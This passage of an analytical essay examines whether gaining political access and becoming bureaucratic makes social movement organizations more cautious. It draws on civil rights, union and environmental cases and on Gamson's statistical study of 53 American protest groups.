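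But Holmes also had unusually many black farmers who owned their land and so could not lose their homes or jobs for registering to vote. Their independence may have produced both the strong movement and the later gains. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because nobody assigned movements to counties at random.

Protest still mattered after the Act. Banerjee, Young and Schwartz, in *Social Movement Targeting and Policy Outcomes*, examined antipoverty funding in all 736 counties of eight southern states from 1965 to 1968. They found that the programs were most fully implemented where black protest was strongest, and that disrupting local businesses was an effective way to win funding. Electoral considerations mattered little without an organized movement. This is good evidence for Piven and Cloward's view of disruption, but the study ends before black voters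 had elected many officials, so it cannot show how effective voting was later.

Access to the poverty programs could also become what Selznick described as formal co-optation. Middle-class whites who did not need the programs often joined the programs' boards to control them, and recruited black members they considered acceptable. *Fighting the War on Poverty in Mississippi* finds that federal money encouraged new black activism but that middle-class whites ultimately shaped how community action worked. In 1966 federal officials moved much of the state's preschool funding from a program that employed many civil rights activists to a new organization run by moderates.

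White families in Mississippi also built institutions, setting up private academies to avoid integrated schools. Andrews (2002) linked the growth of these academies to how well organized both the civil rights movement and its white opponents were. A strong local movement could therefore win a desegregation order and still see white children leave the public schools. A study that tracked only what happened to the movement's leaders would miss this backlash.

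These county comparisons support the claim that local organization helped people gain from the new laws. They cannot show whether the vote itself demobilized the movement, because the Act applied to every Mississippi county at the same time, leaving none for comparison. The timing of the decline in protest after the mid-1960s fits Piven and Cloward's account of absorbed leaders, but it also fits other explanations, including police repression, the split over Black Power and the end of legal segregation.

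## Whether single organizations grow cautious or radical over time

Among civil rights organizations, the NAACP's national office kept to litigation for decades, while SNCC moved from lunch-counter sit-ins to Black Power in about six years. Michels's argument that leaders come to protect the organization for its own sake fits the NAACP much better than SNCC. Sociologists have followed single organizations for years or decades to find out how general his pattern is.

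### Zald and Ash's conditions

The standard reply to Michels began as an exam answer. In *Now We Are Almost Fifty!*, Garner and Zald (2012) recall that Roberta Ash, later Garner, took the final exam in a 1963 seminar instead of writing a paper. Zald asked for three or four propositions drawn from the class discussions, and when he read hers, he thought they could write an article together.

In a 1966 article, Zald and Ash challenged what they called the Weber-Michels model, which predicts that a movement organization will become more conservative and put its own survival ahead of its goals. The model combines Michels's argument with Max Weber's idea that a following built around an inspiring leader gradually adopts formal offices and rules. Zald and Ash agreed that the predicted changes happen under some conditions, but argued that under others an organization may disappear, merge, split,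 or become more radical or more democratic.

Whether an organization grows cautious or radical depends partly on public sentiment. When interest in its cause rises, it gains money and recruits and can take more risks. When interest falls, its leaders must change its aims, find other income or accept that it will shrink.

A group with a single specific goal can collapse after achieving it, because its members have no reason to stay. Some groups find a new goal, as the March of Dimes did when it turned to birth defects after vaccines had brought polio under control. Repeated failure also drives people away. Zald and Ash thought Michels's pattern was most likely in a "becalmed" organization, one that has secured a place but is no longer getting closer to its goal. Its members grow apathetic, and its leaders come to rely on jobs and other material rewards to hold it together.

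The openness of membership also matters. An exclusive organization requires long training or strict discipline, for example, while an inclusive one may ask for little more than dues. Zald and Ash expected exclusive groups to resist outside pressure to soften their goals but to split more often, and inclusive groups to fade faster and join coalitions more readily. They also expected that when an established staff replaces a founding leader, the main body will become more conservative and radical splinter groups will leave. A researcher who followed only the main body would then report moderation, even though the radicals were still active in separate groups.

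Competition can have a similar effect. Zald and McCarthy (1979), in *Social Movement Industries*, argue that inclusive groups with similar goals compete mainly by specializing, so that one litigates, another lobbies and a third protests. They expect open conflict when money runs short. The NAACP's Legal Defense Fund separated from the NAACP in 1957 to keep donations to it tax-deductible, and for 22 years donors often confused the two. When funding for civil rights groups was declining, for example, the NAACP decided to try to stop the Fund from raising money under the NAACP's initials. If groups specialize, one can grow more cautious while its movement does not, provided that people who want to protest can join another group.

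Zald and Ash's last proposition is the most damaging to Michels's theory. They argue that an organization with apathetic members and entrenched leaders will become more radical if its leaders are more radical than its members.

The theory lists so many conditions that almost any organization's history can be made to fit one of them afterwards, so it is more useful when applied to new cases. Researchers who tested nine of its propositions on two small anti-pornography groups found general support, but had to explain the exceptions by what the leaders wanted, how specific the goals were, and what members got out of taking part.

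### Survival without influence

The best-known example of goal displacement is the movement started by Francis Townsend, a California doctor. In 1933 Townsend proposed that the government pay $200 a month to every retired American over sixty, provided they spent it within the month. Clubs formed across the country to demand the plan. In August 1935 Congress passed the Social Security Act, which gave the elderly much less than he had proposed. According to the Social Welfare History Project, Townsend's supporters kept agitating, and the movement peaked in the months after the law passed. Under Edelman's theory, a grand new law should have reassured them and quieted the movement.

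The Townsend movement later shrank, and Messinger studied what remained of it in a 1955 article. The national leaders had turned to selling vitamins and other goods under the Townsend name, and many local clubs had become places to play cards and meet friends. These activities kept the organization going but did little to win pensions.

This is good evidence that an organization can outlive its purpose, but weak evidence that access or bureaucracy causes movements to decline. The public lost interest first, as the economy recovered and other pensions became available, and the vitamin sales came afterwards, so goal displacement looks more like a result of decline than a cause. Officials also had not made the leaders more moderate by giving them seats.

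The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), which campaigned against alcohol, declined without accepting moderate drinking, even though doing so might have helped it survive after national Prohibition ended in 1933. *Social Structure and Moral Reform* (Gusfield, 1955) documents this using the WCTU's journals and reports and interviews with its leaders. Before Prohibition, the WCTU had promoted temperance as a humanitarian reform that would help the poor. After repeal, its publications expressed moral indignation at the life of the upper middle class. Between 1885 and 1950, its local leaders increasingly came from lower down the social scale.

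Gusfield therefore found that the WCTU became isolated rather than moderate. It kept its central demand and lost the dominant social classes' support, which had once made it powerful. This is some evidence against the view that a movement keeps its strength by refusing to compromise, although the WCTU would probably have lost influence whatever it did once the public had turned against Prohibition.

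### Radicals on the payroll

Craig Jenkins's *Radical Transformation of Organizational Goals* (1977) describes a case that matches Zald and Ash's prediction about radical leaders. The Migrant Ministry of the National Council of Churches, a federation of mostly Protestant denominations, had long provided migrant farm workers with worship, child care and other services. By the later 1960s its staff in California were working for Cesar Chavez's farm workers' union, supporting its strikes and boycotts. Many churchgoers objected, including growers whose workers the union was trying to organize.

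Jenkins attributes the change to the staff's independence. The ministry's clergy had come to see poverty as a matter of power, and they had enough control over its money and policy to act on that view. Churchgoers would probably have stopped the clergy if they had been able to vote on it. Michels blamed the caution of German party officials on their independence from members, but in the ministry the same independence protected a turn toward disruption. However, the ministry was supporting somebody else's movement, so its staff did not have to worry, as a union's officers would, that a lost strike would destroy their own organization.

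Unions are a harder test, because scholars had long treated them as the standard example of Michels's law. Voss and Sherman (2000), in *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, asked why some American union locals had nevertheless adopted radical goals and tactics. They compared fourteen northern California locals of three national unions, which represented service, hotel and restaurant, and food and commercial workers. They interviewed 29 organizers and officials and gathered other records on each local.

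Most locals followed a "servicing" model, in which paid staff negotiate contracts and handle members' grievances. Voss and Sherman measured how far a local had moved away from this model by the share of its staff who worked on organizing, whether members learned to settle their own grievances, and its use of tactics such as public campaigns against companies. They also looked for efforts to win recognition without going through the National Labor Relations Board, the route unions had come to depend on.

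About a third of the locals had clearly changed. In a summary of the research, Voss (2013), in *What it Takes for Unions to Enlarge Their Mission*, names three conditions that had to occur together:

1. A political crisis in the local brought in new leaders, through an election or through intervention by the national union.
2. Some of the staff had been activists in other movements. In every fully changed local, at least half the staff came from outside the membership, and almost all of these outsiders had such experience.
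3. The national union supported the change with money and trained organizers.

In some cases the national union put the local under trusteeship, suspending its elected leaders and installing its own. Some of these locals became more disruptive because higher-level officials overrode local democracy. Members and staff resisted too, along with officials. Members often wanted to keep the services they were used to and hesitated to try civil disobedience, while staff feared for their power or their jobs.

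Fourteen locals are too few to establish that all three conditions are necessary, since the changed locals may have had other things in common. All three national unions were promoting aggressive organizing in the region, so the study could not include a local whose national union opposed such organizing. *Politics, Leadership and Organizational Change in the U.S. Labor Movement*, a Berkeley dissertation, compares four national unions. By the late 1990s the service and hotel unions had transformed themselves. A large union of public employees had not, and neither had the food and commercial workers' union, although it had endorsed the new tactics.

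### Paid leaders and formal rules

In *The Consequences of Professionalization and Formalization in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1988), a study of thirteen American groups that supported legal abortion, Suzanne Staggenborg distinguishes professional leadership from formal organization, which critics of professionalization often treat as one problem. She defines professional leaders as people who make a paid career of movement work. A formalized organization has written procedures, a fixed division of labor and set criteria for membership. A group can have either without the other. For example, a volunteer association may have elaborate bylaws, and a group led by a salaried organizer may keep no minutes.

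Staggenborg found that volunteers and other nonprofessional leaders started the groups and devised most of the new tactics. Professional managers seldom did either, but they tended to formalize the organizations they took over, partly to make income more stable. Formal structure helped groups survive quiet periods and work in coalitions, and it was associated with lobbying and lawsuits. Informal groups were freer to experiment and take direct action but had much more trouble surviving.

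The National Abortion Rights Action League (NARAL) followed this path after 1973, when the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in *Roe v. Wade*. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* notes that supporters were harder to mobilize after such a decisive victory, and that becoming more professional and formal helped NARAL keep going. Attacks by opponents then helped rebuild the movement. NARAL's turn to conventional tactics did not end direct action by the wider movement. While the national organization lobbied and litigated, local activists protected clinics and escorted women past protesters.

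NARAL may also have changed its tactics in response to its opponents. After *Roe*, opponents of abortion turned to Congress and the state legislatures, for example by seeking to ban public funding of abortions. Even an informal group of volunteers would then have had reason to start lobbying. Staggenborg recognized this, and a study of thirteen groups in a single movement cannot show how much of the change came from formal structure and how much from the opponents' turn to legislation.

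The distinction between having paid staff and having formal rules still matters in practice for an organization worried about becoming too cautious. Replacing paid staff with volunteers might restore some inventiveness, but loosening the rules could leave the group unable to survive until the next upheaval.

### Unions whose members could remove their leaders

*Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an exception to Michels's rule that members lose control of their leaders. The International Typographical Union, which represented American printers, had two lasting internal parties that competed in regular elections, and incumbents sometimes lost.

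Lipset, Trow and Coleman traced this to the printers' circumstances. Printers often worked odd hours and socialized with one another, so they had clubs and friendships that the union's officers did not control. The locals were older than the national union and guarded their independence. Printing also paid well, so a defeated officer could return to the trade without losing much income or status. By contrast, the officials Michels described clung to their posts partly because the alternative was a return to manual labor.

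Because few unions share these conditions, many readers have treated the printers as an exception that supports the general rule. The case also concerns democracy rather than militancy, since members who can remove their leaders may replace them with bolder or more cautious ones.

The United Auto Workers has revived the debate in recent years. One group of insiders, the Administration Caucus, controlled the union for more than seventy years, according to ZNetwork's *No Union Democracy, No Union Revitalization*. In 2020 the union settled a criminal complaint with the US Department of Justice, and a referendum that passed with 64 percent of the vote gave members the right to elect their top officers directly. Members soon replaced the caucus with reformers under Shawn Fain, who led a successful strike against the three big Detroit automakers in 2023.

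One party ruled the United Auto Workers for seven decades, much as Michels would have predicted, and lost power only after federal prosecutors intervened. The crisis opened the way for new leaders, as in the locals that Voss and Sherman found transformed. It is less clear that democracy produced the union's militancy, because the old leadership had also struck General Motors for about six weeks in 2019.

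Elections have not prevented conflict within the union. Its executive board split in February 2024 amid bitter accusations, and The American Prospect reported in April 2026 that the rift persisted and might lead to a fierce contest for the top posts later that year. Against the Current's *UAW* says that the new leaders' plan to double the membership has run into obstacles, partly because of the changed political climate under President Trump and partly because of the split.

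### When each direction appears, and which groups go missing

When leaders do not have to answer to members, an organization seems to move further in the direction its leaders already favor, as the Migrant Ministry did. Leaders are likely to prefer caution when their livelihood depends on the organization and when its income comes from people who dislike disruption. They are more likely to turn radical when they arrive from other movements, when offended supporters cannot cut off the money, and when a crisis has removed their predecessors. When public interest falls, a group can instead stop pursuing its goal or pursue it alone.

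Few of these studies compare groups that had seats with groups that did not, so they are better evidence about organization than about access. The California locals are the most relevant to the strong form of the claim, because some returned to disruption despite having had legal bargaining rights for decades.

All such research is vulnerable to survivorship bias. If cautious groups last longer, old organizations will be mostly cautious even if no organization ever changes. Suppose that 50 cautious and 50 militant groups start in the same year, and that each year 5 percent of the cautious groups and 15 percent of the militant ones close. These invented rates give the following result:

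| Years since founding | Cautious groups left | Militant groups left | Cautious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | about 30 | about 10 | 75% |
| 20 | about 18 | about 2 | 90% |

If radical groups dissolve more often than cautious ones, a researcher who surveys the survivors after twenty years might conclude that age makes organizations cautious, even if no group had changed. Following one organization over time avoids this mistake but doesn't show whether that organization is typical of those founded alongside it. Staggenborg reduced the problem by including groups that had dissolved, such as the Chicago Women's Liberation Union. Voss and Sherman studied union locals that were still operating, so their cases would exclude any local that had turned to disruption and collapsed as a result.

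## Budgets, staff and letters of the Washington environmental groups

The largest American environmental groups have had little trouble surviving. After 1970 they changed from volunteer clubs into professional organizations, and several are now bigger than ever. Critics accuse them of losing touch with people who live near pollution and of having too few organized supporters to pass laws that industry opposes.

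### From clubs to professional offices

The Sierra Club, founded in 1892, was for most of its first eighty years a club of hikers and climbers whose volunteers defended wild land. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and over the next few years Congress passed the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act. These laws required federal agencies to make thousands of technical decisions and let citizens sue over many of them. Groups that wanted to influence the decisions needed lawyers, scientists and lobbyists. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), founded in 1967, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), founded in 1970, specialized in this work from early on, and the older clubs hired their own experts.

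Fundraising letters sent to millions of homes helped pay for the environmental groups' growth. The Sierra Club had roughly 100,000 members in 1970 and more than half a million in 1990. The National Audubon Society had 315 employees in 1990, according to National Geographic's *The Activists Fighting Against the Exclusionary History of the Environmental Movement*. Two decades later it had 700, and High Country News gives its 2008 revenue as $104 million. The Wilderness Society grew much less, from 130 professional employees in 1990 to a total staff of 138.

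These numbers are a poor measure of mobilization, because a member recruited by mail might do no more than send a check once a year. They also don't show that the groups gave up disruption, since the old clubs had seldom disrupted anything. It matters more whether the professionals failed to build something they later needed.

Other people were confronting polluters directly. The April 1990 *Los Angeles Times* article "Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists" describes some 5,000 small groups, many of which had fewer than 100 members and were run from homes or churches. In Ponca City, Oklahoma, residents found orange sludge in their basements and traced it to decades of oil operations. They camped on the lawn of the state capitol for three months and sued Conoco, which owned the local refinery. The company settled for $23 million, which bought out 400 homes and compensated another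 500 families.

### The letters of 1990

Early in 1990, the Gulf Coast Tenant Leadership Development Project, a New Orleans housing group, joined other social justice groups in a letter criticizing the "whiteness" of the large environmental organizations. On March 16, the Southwest Organizing Project (1990), a community group in Albuquerque, New Mexico, followed with a letter to the "Group of Ten," the national organizations whose leaders had been meeting to coordinate since the early 1980s. About a hundred clergy, tribal leaders, academics and organizers signed this second letter.

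The signers made three main charges:

- **Staffing.** They said that the lack of people of color in senior jobs and on boards reflected a history of "racist and exclusionary practices."
- **Funding.** They named Exxon, Dow, Waste Management and other companies as donors, and argued that groups accountable to polluters could not represent the people those companies harmed.
- **Decisions.** The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had backed a national monument that took in 13,000 acres of the Acoma Pueblo's ancestral land. Audubon and the Nature Conservancy opposed sheep grazing that a Chicano cooperative project in a poor part of northern New Mexico considered essential.

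The signers called on the groups to stop operating in communities of color within 60 days and not to resume until leaders from those communities made up 35 to 40 percent of their staff. They also wanted a list of nonwhite employees with job types and salary ranges. Some groups had already sent staffing information, but the signers considered it too vague.

The charge about staffing is easy to confirm. Only five of the Wilderness Society's 130 professionals belonged to racial minorities, and Audubon had three black employees. The charge about funding is weaker, because the signers listed donors without tracing any decision to a donation. The land disputes are good evidence that the groups served a narrow constituency, but professionalization may not have been the cause. Pearson's *Green Groups Still Mostly White, Diversity Study Finds* reports that when the Sierra Club polled its members in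 the early 1970s, only 15 percent strongly favored taking up social justice issues, so a club run entirely by its volunteers might have made the same choices.

In May, activists from the same region wrote in a friendlier tone to Greenpeace and eight other groups that had supported them. The Southwest Network for Environmental and Economic Justice (1990) thanked Greenpeace for its help but recommended that people of color make up half of its staff and board within a year. It also asked for money, training, shared decisions, and fundraising that did not compete with local groups' own.

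### The replies and the 1991 summit

The large groups conceded that they had poor records of hiring minorities but denied racist motives, according to AlterNet's *Greens Get Real* (2000). Several invited their critics to meetings and promised to recruit. Michael Fischer, the Sierra Club's executive director, told the Los Angeles Times that minorities rarely applied for its professional jobs. The Southwest Network called such explanations a "cop-out." Gerry Stover, a black recruiter who worked for the groups, blamed low salaries and the expectation that applicants had already volunteered in the movement.

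Fischer later told High Country News that the Albuquerque letter first irritated him and then became useful. He had been trying to persuade a reluctant board to fund communities fighting toxic dumps, and one board member, trembling with anger, had accused him of turning the club into a "social welfare organization." Fischer, a professional, was more willing to change than the elected board, just as the Migrant Ministry's paid clergy were more willing to change than churchgoers.

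In October 1991, activists held the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit in Washington. Contemporary accounts reported more than 600 leaders, while Mazur's *30th anniversary of 1st National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit* gives 1,100 delegates. Fischer and John Adams of the NRDC sat on stage through three hours of criticism and then had three minutes to reply.

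The delegates adopted seventeen principles, including a right to take part as equal partners at every level of environmental decision-making. They set out to build a movement "of all peoples of color," according to the preamble reprinted by Orcutt (1998) in *Principles of Environmental Justice*. This supports Guerrero's recollection in *Letter of intent* that the people who wrote the 1990 letters wanted environmentalists to join a wider struggle for economic and social justice, and were not asking for a place on the big groups' agenda.

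Southern Exposure's *Clean Dreams* (1993) reports growing local activism in the new movement, but also quarrels over leadership and "keen competition" for shrinking funds. These problems appeared before President Bill Clinton's 1994 executive order on environmental justice formally recognized the movement across the federal government, so this recognition cannot have caused them.

Twenty years after the letters, the Sierra Club had twelve environmental justice organizers and a program budget of about $1 million, a little over 1 percent of its 2008 revenue. Its officials said the program resulted directly from the letter. The National Parks Conservation Association had started a cultural diversity program by 1996 and ended it in 2003. Fred Krupp of the EDF called the letter "galvanizing" but said its demand to stop operating ignored good working relationships in the places where the EDF had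 offices.

Working with communities could also mean taking sides within them. In 2009, the Hopi Tribal Council symbolically banned the Sierra Club and three other groups from its land because they had helped close a power plant that bought Hopi coal. Many leaders of the campaign against coal were themselves Hopi or Navajo.

### Staff, boards and grants since then

Dorceta Taylor, an environmental sociologist, surveyed nearly 300 environmental organizations, government agencies and foundations for a 2014 study. She found that people of color made up no more than about 16 percent of their staffs, although they were more than a third of the US population. Green 2.0, a watchdog group founded around the same time, has since published annual figures on staff diversity at large environmental nonprofits.

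| Year | Who counted, and whom | People of color |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Stover's estimate for professionals at leading groups | 2% |
| 2014 | Taylor, staff of nearly 300 organizations | at most about 16% |
| 2020 | Green 2.0, staff of large nonprofits | about 26% |
| 2022 | Green 2.0, full-time staff of 68 nonprofits | 36.5% |

The table exaggerates the speed of the change, because Taylor studied a broader set of organizations than Green 2.0, whose figures come from groups that agree to answer. The increase is still large, and it extended to leadership. People of color led 31 percent of the groups in 2022, according to Nexus Media. Hispanic people were less represented on boards than on staff in 2023, with 7.6 percent of board seats and nearly 12 percent of full-time jobs, according to Axios' *Anti-DEI efforts apparently hurting environmental sector* (2023).

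Green 2.0 (2024) reported that the share of full-time staff of color "fell by 9%" from 2023 to 2024, the first decline in the series. This could mean a drop of nine percentage points, or of 9 percent of the earlier share, which would be only three or four points.

Funding has changed less than hiring. Researchers at the New School's Tishman Environment and Design Center examined grants by twelve large environmental funders in 2016 and 2017 and found that about 1 percent of the $1.34 billion went to environmental justice organizations. This resembles the channeling of civil rights money toward moderate groups, although small local organizations may also lack the staff to apply for large grants. Inside Philanthropy's *Green Funders Show Improvement on Diversity* (2023) reports that more than half of the funders Green 2.0 approached in 2023 did not share data on their own diversity, compared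 with fewer than a fifth of nonprofits.

Large groups could therefore meet much of the demand about staffing while keeping control of money and priorities, as in Selznick's formal co-optation. Researchers can't tell from hiring figures whether they did. They would need records of how new staff and board members changed particular decisions, such as which lawsuits to bring.

### The climate bill of 2009–10

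In January 2007, the EDF and the NRDC joined two other nonprofits and ten large companies, including General Electric, DuPont and BP's American arm, in the US Climate Action Partnership. The members hoped to agree on terms before Congress wrote a bill, so that both parties could vote for a bill that major companies already accepted. They chose cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets companies trade them.

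The partnership published a detailed blueprint in January 2009, and House Democrats drew on it for their bill, which set a target of cutting emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020. To win over industry and its allies in Congress, the bill would have given away most permits at first and let companies cover part of their emissions by paying for reductions elsewhere, known as offsets. The House passed it by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010. Senate leaders gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote.

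Friends of the Earth opposed the bill from outside the partnership. Its retired president, Brent Blackwelder, told High Country News that the bill perpetuated toxic hot spots because a plant could buy permits and keep polluting its neighbors. He compared the offsets to buying "indulgences." He wanted President Barack Obama to use the existing Clean Air Act instead of the bill. Friends of the Earth had 28 employees and about $4 million in revenue in 2008, while the EDF and the NRDC, which had chosen the insider strategy, together had about $240 million.

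Theda Skocpol published the best-known diagnosis in 2013. In her account, the partnership bargained skillfully with companies but had no organized base outside Washington to press wavering legislators. Its allies spent heavily on advertising, which might improve poll numbers but did not create local groups that a senator had to worry about. Opponents had conservative organizations and Tea Party activists who could threaten Republicans in primaries. She recommended a simpler policy that would return permit revenue to citizens, giving ordinary people a reason to defend it.

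Others blame the recession, party polarization or Senate rules. Unemployment reached 10 percent in late 2009, which made higher energy prices hard to defend. Most bills needed the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and the Democrats held at most 60 seats, so they could not lose any of their own votes without Republican help. Several Democratic senators represented states that depended on coal or heavy industry.

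Skocpol responds by comparing the climate bill with health care reform. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in March 2010, during the same recession and with almost no Republican support. A coalition of unions and community groups had organized for it in most states. This makes it hard to blame the climate bill's failure on the recession or polarization alone, but the two bills differed in other ways. Obama gave health care priority, the law offered millions of people insurance, and Democrats could finish it through a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster.

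Democrats used that procedure again in 2022 to pass a large climate law with 50 senators and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, which supports the explanation based on Senate rules. But climate activists had by then built a much larger following, and the law relied on subsidies instead of a cap, so its passage does not refute Skocpol. The 2010 failure shows that access to a bill's drafting is not enough to pass it. It is weaker evidence that access demobilized anyone, since the partnership's members had not led a mass movement they could call off.

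### What lawyers and statutes could do

The best defense of the professional groups is that people can put pollution on the agenda by protesting, but they cannot draft an emissions standard or check whether a factory meets it that way. In the 1970s, for example, the NRDC won a court order requiring the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a limit on lead in the air. Ten national groups jointly published Friends of the Earth's *Indictment* (1982), a critique of President Ronald Reagan's record from strip mining to toxic chemicals. Unlike Edelman's unorganized public, these groups had staff whose job was to monitor what happened after a law passed.

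Luke Cole, a lawyer for poor communities in California, thought lawsuits could weaken a local struggle. Sullivan (1993), in *Environmental Justice*, summarizes his argument that courts favor the side with more money and that handing a fight to lawyers takes it away from residents. Cole wanted litigation to grow out of local organizing.

Two California cases show how this could work. Mothers of East Los Angeles, a group of Latino women, lobbied for years against a hazardous waste incinerator in nearby Vernon. The NRDC joined a lawsuit against the incinerator in 1990, and the company abandoned the project in 1992. In Kettleman City, where 95 percent of residents were Latino, a local group's long campaign against another incinerator led to a lawsuit. A judge overturned the county's approval in 1992, citing an inadequate environmental review and the failure to translate documents into Spanish.

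By contrast, Sullivan reports that residents of black neighborhoods in Texas and Georgia lost constitutional challenges to waste sites because they could not prove intentional discrimination. The Kettleman City residents could use an environmental review law without having to prove intent. Professionals had helped to write and defend the statutes that gave community groups this option.

The events of 2025 showed that the legal form of a policy gain affects how easily it can be reversed. Clinton's 1994 directive to federal agencies was an executive order, so President Donald Trump could revoke it with a signature, and did so in January 2025. In March, the EPA announced that it would close its environmental justice offices in Washington and all ten regions. It also canceled grants to community organizations. Recipients sued with the help of Earthjustice and other legal groups, but a federal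 district judge dismissed their case that August.

Only Congress can repeal the Endangered Species Act, but an administration can weaken the rules that implement it. Tyagi (2026), in *How environmental groups fight back against Trump's attack on ESA*, describes the law as facing "dramatic deregulation." Groups with their own lawyers and private donors are better placed to resist than those that relied on federal grants. Earthjustice's *Financial Statements* reports that the group had about 150 employees around 2010 and now has 600 full-time staff. In a message to donors, it also reports more than 150 new pieces of litigation since January 2025, which measures activity rather than cases won.

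Rogers-Wright (2025) argues in *Basis for Climate and Environmental Liberation* that racism and "elite capture" could weaken the environmental justice movement, and calls for a return to radical struggle. The closed offices fit part of that criticism, since the movement had gained access that a later president could withdraw. But protest alone would not have protected the canceled grants unless it could harm the interests of an administration that had little need of the protesters' votes.

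## Statistical comparisons across many groups and states

The defeat of the 2010 climate bill had too many possible causes to show whether insider groups do worse than disruptive ones. Statistical studies look for patterns across dozens of groups or all the states. William Gamson's data on American protest groups are relevant to the argument about access, as is a long series of tests of whether the riots of the 1960s increased the number of people on welfare.

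### Gamson's 53 groups

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), Gamson tested pluralism, the view that American politics is open to any group that organizes and uses the proper channels. He drew 53 groups at random from hundreds that existed between 1800 and 1945, according to *What Works?* (Fuller 2005), a review of research on nonviolent action. Each group had to be mobilizing people who were not yet organized, against an opponent outside their ranks. Random sampling reduced the usual bias toward strong, famous movements. But Gamson could use only groups that historians had written enough about, and small groups that failed quickly often left little trace.

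Gamson counted a group as accepted if its opponents had dropped their hostility or indifference and consulted it, negotiated with it, formally recognized it, or gave its members positions in their own organization. He counted it as winning new advantages if the people it spoke for got most or all of what it sought during the challenge or within fifteen years of its end. He relied on other scholars' histories of the groups wherever he could, and admitted that his method "ripped each from its historical context."

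| | New advantages | No new advantages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 20 (full response) | 5 (co-optation) | 25 |
| **Not accepted** | 6 (preemption) | 22 (collapse) | 28 |

Of the accepted groups, 80 percent also won new advantages, compared with 21 percent of the others. Co-optation in Gamson's sense, acceptance without gains, was the rarest outcome. This counts against the strong form of the claim, but it doesn't show that acceptance produced the gains. A powerful group may win both acceptance and gains, and opponents may recognize a group because they have already decided to give in. Only five groups were co-opted, too few to show what such groups have in common. Giugni notes that Gamson hardly used the four categories in his statistical analysis and mostly treated acceptance and new advantages separately.

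Bureaucratic and centralized groups succeeded more often than other groups, while groups that split into factions succeeded less often. Gamson called a group bureaucratic if it had a written constitution or charter, a formal list of members and at least three levels of hierarchy, and centralized if one leader or committee held most of the power. Groups also did better when they pursued a single issue or when they offered members personal benefits for joining, as the NWRO did with its grants.

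Unruly groups also did well. Fifteen of the 53 groups had violent encounters. Eight of these fought, and six of the eight won new advantages. The other seven were attacked and did not fight back, and none of them won anything. Critics of organization can cite the success of the groups that fought, but this is compatible with the success of bureaucratic groups that its defenders can cite, since a union with a constitution and a membership list can still call a strike.

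Many sociologists took the result to mean that violence works. *Three Perspectives on Three Books* (Williams, Gamson and Tilly 1981) surveyed how others had used the study, and in it Gamson complained that readers had dropped his caveats. Violence was a central strategy for only one or two of the groups. He also thought it grew out of confidence and impatience rather than desperation, in which case some groups may have used violence because they were already winning.

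Chance is another possible explanation. Of the 38 groups that met no violence, 20 won new advantages, or 53 percent. Six of the eight fighters did, or 75 percent, but if two of those six had failed, the fighters' rate would have been 50 percent, slightly below that of the peaceful groups. Chance is a less likely explanation for the failure of all seven passive victims, because a result that extreme would occur only about once in a hundred samples if being attacked made no difference. This suggests that repression defeats movements, although opponents may also have chosen to attack groups that were already weak.

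### Reanalyses of the same groups

Gamson printed his whole data set in the book, so others could check his conclusions. He had compared groups on one characteristic at a time, which can make the wrong characteristic look like the cause. If bureaucratic groups also tended to have modest goals, for example, those goals might explain their success.

Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, used regression and related methods to consider several characteristics together. The most important was whether a group wanted to displace its opponents, and groups that threatened to replace or destroy established ones usually failed. The number of allies, the absence of factions, specific and limited goals, and willingness to use sanctions came next in importance. Violence added little to the predictions because established groups reacted to it unpredictably.

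The finding about displacement is partly a matter of definition, since an organization can hardly accept a challenger that wants to abolish it. It also points to a problem with using success rates to study co-optation. Critics fear that access leads movements to replace large demands with small ones, but a group that did so would be more likely to get most of what it asked for and therefore to be counted as a success.

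In 1980, Jack Goldstone made the most serious challenge to Gamson's conclusions. He disputed which groups belonged in the sample and how Gamson had measured success, and after making changes he found that organization and tactics had no effect. He then used a stochastic model, which treats success as an event that may occur at any time with some probability, and found that the timing of success was unrelated to how a group was organized or what it did. Goldstone concluded that groups win when a broad national crisis occurs.

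If Goldstone is right, organizers on both sides of the debate have overestimated how much their choices matter. They would still have one good reason to build an organization, since a group has to survive until a crisis arrives and informal groups often don't. Gamson replied in the *American Journal of Sociology* that Goldstone had neglected the theory and the historical cases behind the numbers. Their positions were closer than the exchange suggests, since Gamson had also found that political crises seemed to affect outcomes, but they disagreed about whether anything else did.

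Later reanalyses mostly supported Gamson. John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross (1981) compared three possible sources of success: the protesters themselves, third parties such as supporters and police, and the wider situation. They found that the factors protesters control mattered most, particularly their beliefs and goals and, to a lesser extent, their organization. Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof (1992) repeated the analysis on three versions of the sample: Gamson's, one with Goldstone's changes and one with their own. They looked only at new advantages, so acceptance alone did not count as success. Groups did better when they did not try to displace their opponents and did not split.

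The evidence that factions harm groups is therefore stronger than the evidence that bureaucracy helps them. Frey and his coauthors suggest that factions compete for resources and fight each other instead of their opponents. Losing could also cause factions, because members of a losing group have more to quarrel about. And if Meyer and Laschever are right that a sympathetic official response divides moderates from radicals, access could hurt a movement by splitting it. Testing this with Gamson's data would require a record of whether the offer of access or the split came first.

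### Small numbers, many unions

Fifty-three groups is a small sample for this kind of analysis. If half of them have some characteristic and half do not, the success rates of the two halves must differ by about 27 percentage points to be statistically significant by a standard test. The analysis could easily miss a moderate effect of bureaucracy in either direction, which weakens Goldstone's negative result as well as Gamson's positive ones.

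About twenty of the groups represented an occupation, and most of these were unions. When an employer signs a contract with a union, it accepts the union as a spokesman and also grants what is often the union's main demand. That one event counts toward both of Gamson's measures, acceptance and gains, so the two seem more closely connected than they might be for other movements. Unions also nearly always have constitutions and membership lists, so part of the apparent advantage of bureaucracy may come from the success of American unions, especially after the law began requiring employers to bargain with them.

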